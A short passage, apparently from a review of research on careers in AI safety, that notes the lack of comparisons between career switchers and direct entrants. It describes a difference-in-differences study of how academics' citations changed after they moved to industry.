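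None of the surveys or career datasets described so far compares switchers with people who went directly into safety work. Jurowetzki and colleagues' study comes closest in method. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in citations after academics moved to industry with the change for others over the same period. The movers' influence rose at first and then declined as they spent more time in industry. The study did not examine safety work, but it shows that researchers can use public records to study the effect of a career move as well as its frequency.
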